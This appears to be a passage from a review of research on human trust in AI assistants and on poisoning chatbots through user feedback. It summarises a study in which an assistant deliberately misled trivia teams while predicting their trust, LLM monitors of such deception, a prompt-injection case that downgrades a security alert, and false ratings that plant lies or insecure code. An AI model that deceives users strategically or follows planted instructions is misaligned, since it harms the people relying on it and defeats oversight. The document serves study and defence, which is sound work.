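The memory weight, α, determines how much past experience counts. In the paper's simulation, α is 0.8, reliance starts at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.7. If the AI fails badly and receives a score of 0.1, the new reliance is

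0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

This is below 0.7, so the person stops relying on the AI. After a milder failure with a score of 0.3, reliance would be exactly 0.70, and the person would keep relying on it. The full model also includes the person's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and urgency, but Fan and colleagues leave these out when they analyse the effect of a failure.

The paper's formulas can be used to compare an early failure with a late one. In a series of ten tasks, the model normally errs on 20% and the person on 10%, but the model is forced to fail on one task. If that failure comes first, the person does the other nine tasks alone, and the average error is (1 + 9 × 0.10)/10 = 0.19. If it comes last, the person has relied on the model throughout, and the average error is (9 × 0.20 + 1)/10 = 0.28. Without a forced failure, the average error is 0.20.

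The early failure leads to slightly fewer errors than no failure. It adds one error, but the person then does the remaining work and makes half as many errors as the model would. The person would have done better still by working alone from the start, with an average error of 0.10. The failure helps only because the person was relying on a less accurate model, and it would not help if the person's error rate were above about 11%.

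Losing trust in an AI does harm when the AI is more accurate than the person working with it. For example, an AI might err on 5% of tasks and a person on 15%. If one AI error leads the person to work alone for the next 20 tasks, they will make two more errors on average than the AI would have, so the loss of trust does more damage than the original error.

In their simulation, Fan and colleagues found that the damage depended on both the number and the timing of failures, because people who had lost trust no longer used the AI. They also varied the accuracy of the person and the AI, and the person's trust threshold. An accurate person could compensate for a weak model, and a low threshold, meaning that the person trusted the AI easily, made the system more vulnerable.

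### Testing the reliance model

No people took part in the simulation, so its results follow from its assumptions. The calculation with ten tasks makes two particularly strong assumptions: that the person never returns to the AI after the forced failure, and that the AI's ordinary errors do not reduce reliance. The table shows how the average error changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Forced failure first | Forced failure last | No forced failure |
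|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The person returns to the AI after two tasks alone | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The person errs on 30% of tasks instead of 10% | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The person gives up the AI for good after any error | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the late failure does less harm than the early one. An AI that errs on 20% of tasks has only a 13% chance of getting nine in a row right, so someone who gives up on it after one visible error will usually have done so before the late failure.

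The second row follows from the paper's formula if the person keeps looking at the AI's answers and sees that they are good. Two scores of 0.85 would raise reliance from 0.66 to 0.73, and the person would start using the AI again. However, in the paper's description of the simulation, the AI gets a low score whenever the person distrusts and overrides it, even if its answer was right, so trust never recovers. In practice, recovery depends on whether people who have stopped using an AI's advice can still find out that it was good. Hospitals that hide unpopular recommendations prevent them from finding out.

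The paper is also inconsistent about memory. Its written analysis assumes a low memory weight, so the latest experience dominates, but its simulation uses a weight of 0.8, so past experience dominates. With a weight of 0.2, the same failure would cut reliance from 0.8 to 0.24, but a single good score of 0.85 would raise it to 0.73. Both versions give good and bad scores equal weight, although Fan and colleagues cite research showing that bad experiences affect people more than good ones.

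The simulation draws the person's errors and the model's errors independently, which is surprising because the paper criticises others for assuming independence. The two parties are still connected, because the AI's past performance determines whose answer counts. But the AI never changes how the person judges a task, whereas the AI in Glickman and Sharot's study led participants to see faces as sadder. The simulation also has no tasks that are hard for both parties. On such tasks, a person who stops relying on the AI would be more likely to make the same mistake alone.

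Real people also give an AI's answers partial weight, rather than simply adopting or ignoring them. In an experiment described in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), help from an AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave its answers only about a quarter of the weight they should have. These workers would have gained from relying on the AI more, unlike the person in Fan and colleagues' main example, who would gain from relying less on the assistant.

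The simulated AI never learns from the person. Its normal error rate is 20% both before and after the person loses trust in it. The AI's outputs affect the person's reliance on it, but not the reverse, so the simulation does not contain a complete feedback loop.

### What people trust from one answer to the next

In a later study by the same researchers, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 human participants rated how much they trusted 40 AI answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but came with plausible explanations.

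Participants' trust depended mainly on the current answer. They trusted right answers 0.37 points more than wrong ones on average, but whether the previous answer had been right made a difference of only about 0.01 points. Trust also declined by 0.005 points per task, or 0.2 points over the whole series.

This looks very different from a model in which 80% of reliance carries over from one task to the next. But participants apparently never learned which answers were wrong, and many therefore had no failure to react to. The study also measured how much they trusted each answer without asking them to use it to make decisions.

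People need to notice an error before it can reduce their trust, and whether they notice often depends on what they already know. When participants judged an answer mainly by its explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they used their own knowledge, the figures were 4.47 and 5.76. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well on easy questions, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

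Fan and colleagues also looked at runs of answers that a participant rated between 1 and 3, which they counted as detected attacks. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one low rating but close to 2.0 after ten in a row. They conclude that repeated detection reduces trust. However, a participant who distrusts every answer will also give a long run of low ratings, so part of this difference probably comes from comparing different people.

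### The trivia experiment

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) gave real teams an AI assistant that deliberately misled them. Seventy-five university students played a trivia game in 25 teams of three. In each of the 25 rounds, players chose a difficulty level and answered a question individually. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question in a chat, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team kept the points it had given to anyone with the right answer. Players then saw the right answer and their score.

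One chat log in the paper shows how the assistant could influence a discussion. Two of the three players had chosen Berkshire, while the third and the assistant had chosen Hertfordshire. One of the first two then moved towards Hertfordshire, "only because AI is saying that".

For the first ten rounds, the assistant behaved normally and was right 75% of the time. This made it valuable to the players, who found the questions difficult. In the early rounds for which the paper reports their accuracy, players answered 55% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones correctly.

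In each of the last 15 rounds, the assistant chose whether to mislead the team. The players did not know this. The assistant based its choice on everyone's record of right and wrong answers and on a prediction of how much the players would trust it. A wrong answer harms the team only if someone gives it points, so the assistant had to balance doing harm against losing trust. The players' answers influenced what the assistant did next, so this experiment did contain a complete feedback loop.

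The researchers tested two versions, which differed in how they predicted trust. One used a formula based on psychological research and played with 12 teams. The other used a small machine-learning model trained on data from players, and played with 13 teams.

| Version | Teams | Average score compared with the first ten rounds | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model | 13 | Lower | Below 0.01 |
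| Psychological formula | 12 | Lower | 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant's behaviour had no effect. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the harm done by the machine-learning version, but it could well explain the result for the other version. The machine-learning version also did significantly more harm than the other one (p below 0.05). The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological formula predicted trust nearly as well, so a small advantage in prediction may have been enough to produce the difference in harm.

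Players gradually gave fewer points to the assistant's answers, most clearly in teams with the machine-learning version. The points they gave to their best and worst teammates' answers barely changed. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learned to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm, and did not learn which teammate to trust instead.

An invented example shows why this second failure matters. A player gives 40 of 100 points to the assistant and 20 to each of the three people. Only the best player is right, so the team keeps 20 points. Later the player trusts the assistant less and gives it 10 points. In the same situation, the team keeps 30 points if the player splits the 30 points taken from the assistant equally among the three people, but 50 if they all go to the best player.

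In Fan and colleagues' calculation, losing trust in the AI helped because all the work then went to someone more accurate. The trivia teams came to trust the assistant less but did not shift that trust to their most accurate member. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that people may be slow to judge one another, or that the players' abilities were too similar to tell apart.

The experiment has no comparison group that kept the normal assistant for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the scores. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because players chose hard questions in 47% of the early rounds and 49% of the later ones in the reported data. More importantly, no team played with an assistant that was wrong just as often but at random. Any assistant that gives more wrong answers will lower the score while people still trust it. The difference between the two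 versions suggests that the choice of when to mislead also mattered, but the experiment cannot show how much of the total harm came from that choice.

A trivia game also differs from most work because each question has one right answer, which players learned within minutes. This helped them discover that the assistant had become unreliable, but it also gave the assistant the accurate record it needed to predict their trust. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and some decisions are never clearly shown to be right or wrong. In such settings, people might trust a misleading assistant for longer, but the assistant would also have less information for predicting their trust. Musaffar and colleagues think that these limits would make their method largely ineffective in the real world. The players were also students with little to lose, and 25 rounds cannot show how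 trust develops over months.

### When teammates make the same mistake

A team can often outvote a member who is wrong if the others do not make the same mistake. If three people each err independently on 10% of tasks, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. But if a shared assistant leads all three to err on the same 10% of tasks, the majority is wrong on all of those tasks, so voting does not lower the error rate.

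In a virtual-reality task reported in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), seventeen people watched the view from a drone and decided whether objects on the ground were targets, while the colour of a marker showed an AI's judgement. When the AI was wrong, participants decided correctly 50.2% of the time with a fast AI and 61.1% with a slower one. The researchers then combined individual answers to simulate teams. Teams of eight were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% with the slower one.

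Baker and colleagues attribute the difference to shared errors. In their view, an instant cue leads everyone to the same wrong answer, while a delay gives people time to form their own impression. This is plausible, but the slower AI was also more accurate overall, which could have affected how people responded to it. When each member is right only about half the time, voting helps little even if their errors are independent. The participants also never worked as a team, so the study cannot show whether discussion would have corrected the errors or spread them.

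### Defences and the evidence for them

The drone results suggest that people should form a judgement before they see the AI's, but the trivia players did this in every round and their scores still fell. Writing down a first answer does not stop people from abandoning it, though it does leave a record of the change, as in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists.

Baker and colleagues also tried to recover people's first impressions from recordings of their brain activity. Adding these signals to the team decision raised the accuracy of eight-person teams with the fast AI from 74.1% to 81.8%. The researchers did this after the experiment and have not yet tested it with teams making live decisions, and few workplaces could ask employees to wear the recording equipment.

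Warnings are much easier to introduce, but people do not always act on them. *Are You Sure?* reports an experiment in which 303 people worked with misleading AI agents in nine scenarios, including some from healthcare and software development. Only 8.6% noticed that the agent was misleading them, and in some scenarios experts were more vulnerable than non-experts. Participants who knew about the risk often failed to protect themselves. *Are You Sure?* concludes that an effective warning should interrupt the work and make the answer easy to check. Vicente and Matute similarly found that general warnings about AI errors helped but did not remove the AI's influence.

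The position paper suggests that users could ask the AI to explain its answer, then look for faults in the reasoning. The later study by the same three researchers gives reason to doubt this, because participants who relied on explanations trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues now propose that software check every figure and citation in an explanation against outside sources and mark those it cannot verify. They have not tested whether this helps people reject wrong answers.

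A second AI could also watch the team. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, gave language models records from the trivia experiment and asked whether the assistant was misleading the players. The models saw the chat, the choices and the division of points, but not the questions. Given ten rounds at a time, GPT-4.1 was right 81.2% of the time and o3 82.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. These models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

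The models tended to classify the assistant as harmless, especially when they had little information. Given only one round, every model without special training classified every example as harmless. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on 50 single rounds, it flagged all the misleading rounds but also about 18% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, a harmless assistant has an 86% chance of being flagged at least once over ten rounds. The researchers therefore required several flags before classifying an assistant as misleading, which gave an accuracy of about 78%.

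A monitor with an accuracy of around 80% would be of limited use where misleading assistants are rare. If one assistant in 100 is misleading, and the monitor is right 81% of the time about both kinds, it would flag about 20 of the 100, of which at most one would be misleading. False alarms can do harm, because people may stop using a good assistant and make more errors without it. A flag is therefore better used to start a closer check than to switch the assistant off. Musaffar and colleagues suggest using such monitors to prompt human intervention or a detailed audit, but have not tested them in live teams or against an assistant that tries to avoid detection.

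Having a language model decide whom to trust, instead of people, would not solve the problem either. In the original trivia study, the researchers asked several models to divide the points using the teams' records and chats. All of them scored significantly worse in the rounds with the misleading assistant. Scores fell the most for the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, partly because they had done better than the others beforehand.

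Fan and colleagues also suggest making people's checks less predictable, so that an attacker cannot tell when someone will accept an answer without checking it. For example, a car could compare its camera's view with map data at random moments. In an office, a person could solve a random 20% of tasks without seeing the AI's answer and then compare the two. If the person catches 90% of errors in those tasks, they have an 18% chance of catching a single misleading answer and a 63% chance of catching at least one of five. Random checks would offer little protection against a single very harmful error, but they would make it hard to mislead someone repeatedly. They would also continue when trust is high and people would otherwise check least. Fan and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they acknowledge that extra checks can slow people down and make a good system less useful.

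Organisations would also have to change their security tests to find out whether such defences work. In a penetration test, experts attack a system to look for weaknesses, and usually succeed if they gain access they should not have. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that an attack should also count as successful if the AI's behaviour defeats the system's purpose. In their example, an attacker plants instructions in a document without breaking into a server or stealing a password. An assistant that sorts security alerts reads the document and downgrades a serious incident, which no human analyst then sees.

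Allahbakhsh and colleagues include interactions between people and AI among the routes that testers should examine, but their proposal contains no experiments. To detect the kind of harm seen in the trivia game, testers would need to include people who have used the assistant long enough to trust it.

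## False feedback that changes a model for everyone

Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings or corrections to change how a model later behaves. It can affect everyone who uses a model retrained on that feedback, whereas the assistant in the trivia game could mislead only the people playing with it. The users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery presumably meant their ratings, but an attacker deliberately approves wrong answers.

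Companies had reasons to think this risk was small. One user's ratings are a tiny share of the total, and users can rate only what the model has written. Researchers also often describe preference training as changing a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether these limits protect a model.

### How one user's ratings reach other users

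The attacker in the study has an ordinary account. They choose what to ask and which answers to approve, but they cannot write the answers or edit the training data. They steer the conversation so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, and approve it when it appears. The company later trains on the rated conversations, which makes the model more likely to produce the approved statement. If the preference carries over from the attacker's unusual conversations to ordinary questions, other users get the false answer too.

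The attacker can reward the false statement only if the model sometimes produces it. If the model already produced it every time, training could do little to make it more frequent. Hillel and colleagues tried this step on GPT-5, which produced the false statement in 43% of attempts, so a more capable model can also be steered this way.

The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 ratings were false, and the rest came from a public dataset. They then asked the trained model questions without any of the attacker's instructions. Multiple-choice questions offered one true and one false statement. For open-ended questions, GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the false claim.

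The false ratings promoted an invented animal, false financial news (such as a sudden 9% fall in US share prices) and insecure code. The code skipped the check that a website is genuine, which could let someone intercept the data. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the ratings promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | Almost no change |
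| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Almost no change |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |
| Invented animal, with a second training method | 11% after | 5% after |

Guessing would give 50% on the multiple-choice questions, so the 51% result means that the model lost its strong preference for the true statement without coming to prefer the false one. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's messages also included the ordinary question that other users might ask.

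### Why the number of false ratings matters

In another test, the researchers mixed 100 false ratings with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Across their tests, the success of the false ratings depended mainly on their number and much less on their share of the total.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that false ratings can change a model for everyone because they all push its weights in the same direction, towards one claim. Ratings of recipes or poems push the weights in unrelated directions, so even thousands of them do little to cancel the false ones. Honest ratings on the same question could cancel them. Many people ask about share prices, and some would reject a false headline. But hardly anyone asks about an obscure chemical or a small company, so an attacker might meet no opposition on those subjects.

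A company may also have fewer ratings than its number of users suggests. The 372 Google developers whom Nam and colleagues followed gave only about 200 ratings in nine weeks. One person adding 100 false ratings would have supplied a third of the total.

The effect at the scale of a popular chatbot is less clear, because 10,000 clean ratings are few by comparison. Research on other kinds of training data gives some reason for concern. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that Anthropic researchers found 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that misleading a model through a fixed set of preferences may take many false ones. Both results could be right if changing a model's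 answers on one subject takes much less feedback than changing its general behaviour.

### Where the attack had little effect

The open-ended tests are closer to ordinary use, because people usually type a question and read the answer. The attack on facts mostly failed in these tests. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false, the model answered questions about the invented animal and the financial news as it would have before. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, 16% of answers contained the false claim. An attacker who supplied half of all ratings would be much harder for the company to overlook than a single user.

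Preference training can change open-ended answers about facts. When the researchers put ordinary questions with approved false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user cannot add training data directly, and the difficulty for an attacker seems to be getting a preference to carry over from their own conversations to normal ones. The comparison between question types is not exact, because the researchers used a lower learning rate and more passes through the data for the open-ended tests.

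Insecure code was easier to promote, and it appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas the invented animal contradicted what the model had already learned. Their written results do not include the rate of insecure code before training, so the size of the increase is unclear. The result still matters for coding assistants because the flawed code runs normally and a developer may well accept it.

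The results also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which trains a model on single ratings such as a thumbs-up. The researchers repeated the attack with DPO, which trains it on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. They call the effects "comparable", but the figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. It is unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either would be far less than the rise of 46 to 60 percentage points with KTO. A company's choice of training method could matter a great deal, though one comparison on one subject is not enough to recommend DPO as a defence.

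The researchers simulated all of this without real users. They assembled the conversations and assigned the ratings by program. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. The models were much smaller than those behind popular chatbots, but larger models are not necessarily safer. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

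### Attempts on real systems

Spammers tried to mislead a learning system through user feedback years before ChatGPT existed. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to weaken Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led anti-abuse research at Google, so this is good evidence that organised groups attack feedback systems when they can profit from it. Bursztein does not say whether any attempt succeeded.

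Laboratory tests had already shown that such an attack could work on a simpler filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

Bursztein also describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app. This shows that people will coordinate false ratings without a financial motive. But the ratings changed a score in an app store, and no model learned from them.

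The best-known chatbot case is Microsoft's Tay, which the company released on Twitter and other services in March 2016. Tay was meant to pick up language from the people who talked to it, and within a day it was praising Hitler. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", but CNN (2016) reported that Tay would also repeat anything a user told it to repeat. Some of the offensive posts were therefore copies, and it is hard to say how much Tay had learned. The case shows that hostile users can quickly find weaknesses in a public chatbot, although Tay's users were sending it messages rather than rating its answers.

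According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator changed DeepSeek's widely used R1 model in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that the company used for training. Users could then get around the model's safety rules. One outsider can therefore poison a commercial model, although this attack used documents rather than ratings.

Companies do train chatbots on ratings from the public. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes how Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from visitors to its BlenderBot 3 website, starting in August 2022, and used data from the site to improve its models, so the route that Hillel and colleagues studied exists. But none of the cases above shows false ratings changing a chatbot's factual answers for other users, nor do the four representative cases, including Tay,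 chosen by INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute. A successful attack might be hard to notice, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Limits on each user

To limit how much any one account contributes to training, Bursztein recommends that companies cap the number of examples per user or give each further example less weight. If a user's second rating counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much, and so on, then 100 false ratings from one account have the combined weight of about five full ratings. But an attacker can open more accounts. The same 100 ratings spread evenly over 20 accounts would have a combined weight of about 46. Bursztein notes that limits on accounts have helped create a black market in accounts.

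How well a limit works also depends on how many messages an attacker needs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A simulated attacker could recognise a chosen model from its answers and vote for it whenever it appeared. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took about 3,100 votes but 206,000 messages, because the site picks the models at random. The site's operators knew of no real attempts at the time.

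Someone poisoning a chatbot, unlike an attacker on Chatbot Arena, does not have to wait for the right model. If the false statement appears in half of the attempts, 100 false ratings take about 200 messages. A limit of 50 messages a day would delay a lone attacker by only four days, compared with about 11 years on Chatbot Arena. The chatbot's operator would also need to limit ratings about the same subject.

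Systems can also limit the influence of each person's feedback instead of its volume. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that a single dishonest rater can make the result of some existing training methods almost arbitrarily bad. The paper's remedy is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and then take the median. If nine people value some quality of an answer at 1 and one person claims to value it at 100, the average is 10.9 but the median is still 1.

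The median reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. The same paper proves that a method which removed the incentive completely could, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible benefit for *k* raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The median also works only when several people have rated the same kind of thing. If the attacker is the only person who has rated an answer about an invented animal, the median is the attacker's opinion.

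### Checking ratings before training

In the MIT study, the attacker's message already contained the false statement or asked for the insecure code. A company could look for this pattern and exclude from training any highly rated answers that mainly repeat what the user supplied. It would lose some honest feedback, such as ratings from people who ask a chatbot to choose between two headlines they have written. An attacker might also find a less obvious way to get the model to produce the false statement.

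Another option is to check whether the approved answer is true. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) tested such checks on small models that learned from a stream of true and false claims. The models learned from the claims rather than from ratings, but a company vetting rated answers would also have to decide what to accept.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the claims, it approved only about 1% of the lies but also rejected about half of the true claims, nearly all of them because no source was available. Two other AI judges rejected 60% to 70% of true updates to familiar facts even when given a trusted source, because the updates contradicted what the judges had learned in training. A company that relied on such a judge would be fairly safe from lies, but would lose many corrections that could teach its model something new.

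The model's own knowledge can also serve as a filter. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured how strongly each claim conflicted with what the original model would have said. At the threshold they chose, this filter held back 76% of lies about familiar facts and 27% of true new facts. It could not distinguish a lie about a familiar fact from a genuine change to that fact. It also did no better than chance at separating lies from true claims about invented people, because the model had no earlier belief for the lies to contradict. The invented animal might pass this filter for the same reason.

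The rule of accepting claims that have a supporting source partly solved the problem, but only when the attacker could not create sources. When the researchers planted sources for 30% of the lies about familiar facts, the system learned 65 lies per 1,000 accepted claims under this rule, compared with 41 for a simulated judge without it. Anyone can publish a web page, so a company would need a list of sources that attackers cannot easily edit.

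### Why general benchmark scores do not change

Before releasing a retrained model, companies usually check that it has not become worse at general tasks. Hillel and colleagues ran such a check with TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects. The score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% when they put the falsehoods directly into the training data, and it was also stable after the attack through ratings.

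A stable score is unsurprising because the test contains no questions about the invented animal. Even if one question in a 1,000-question benchmark concerned the poisoned subject, a wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who wants a lie to go unnoticed also has no reason to damage the model's other knowledge.

Metales and Grabenheinrich built a test of unrelated facts as their main safeguard, but it did not filter out lies. After each small batch of training, their system ran this test and undid the update if the model had lost too much old knowledge. With a simulated judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 15.3% of the learned claims without the test and 14.7% with it. The system undid many updates, which threw out true and false claims together, and the share of new facts that the model learned fell from 67% to 40%.

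A better test would focus on what the ratings could have changed. The company could turn each rated conversation into an ordinary question, ask both the old and new models, and have someone examine the answers that differ. Bursztein similarly recommends running a new filter beside the old one on the same emails before relying on it. Metales and Grabenheinrich think questions close to each new claim might work better than the unrelated questions they used, but they did not try this.

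The form of the questions matters too. The effect of the false ratings about the animal would have shown up in answers to multiple-choice questions, but mostly not in answers to open-ended ones. A user might still encounter it when asking the chatbot to choose between two claims. For code, the company should look at complete solutions, because developers use those.

### Undoing the damage

A company that restores an earlier checkpoint also has to remove the false ratings from its data, or the next round of training can teach the model the same behaviour again. This is easier if the company records which account gave each rating and which ratings went into each checkpoint, because it can then drop every rating from a suspicious account.

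Systems that store feedback as text need similar records, even if nobody retrains the model. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies attacks on systems that use feedback to edit a model's saved written instructions without changing its weights. Restoring the weights would not remove a harmful rule from those instructions, so someone has to find and delete it.

### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

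An attacker can give false ratings in stages, checking how each new version's answers have changed before adjusting the next ratings. This creates a feedback loop, because the attacker's ratings change the model and its new answers influence the ratings they give next. A company that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would let the attacker see results quickly.

Most mathematical guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker chooses all the false data in advance. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead calculate an upper limit on the damage from someone who watches every update. One of the problems they analyse is estimating an average from a stream of data. In its simplest form, the rule is

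new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × latest value,

where η sets how quickly the estimate changes. Say the true average is 0, 5% of the values come from an attacker, and the system rejects any value above 10. An attacker who always sends 10 will shift the estimate to about 0.5 (0.05 × 10). One who watches the estimate can choose each value to suit its current position and may cause larger errors. The guarantee covers the best strategy available to the attacker, and engineers can use it to choose settings that limit the damage.

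Bose and colleagues also derived guaranteed limits on the damage that poisoned data can do to simple linear classifiers. In tests on images with 1% to 5% of the training data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the limit. They then applied the method to a linear reward model that used features from BERT, an older language model, to predict how helpful or correct people would find an answer. They left deep networks, the kind behind current chatbots, to future work.

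A guarantee for a full chatbot would also have to cover errors about specific subjects. In the image tests, the limit applied to average performance on ordinary data, and a model can perform well on average while being wrong about one drug or one company. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes training methods for language models that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences. The attacker in the MIT study both reverses preferences and creates the conversations in which they give them.
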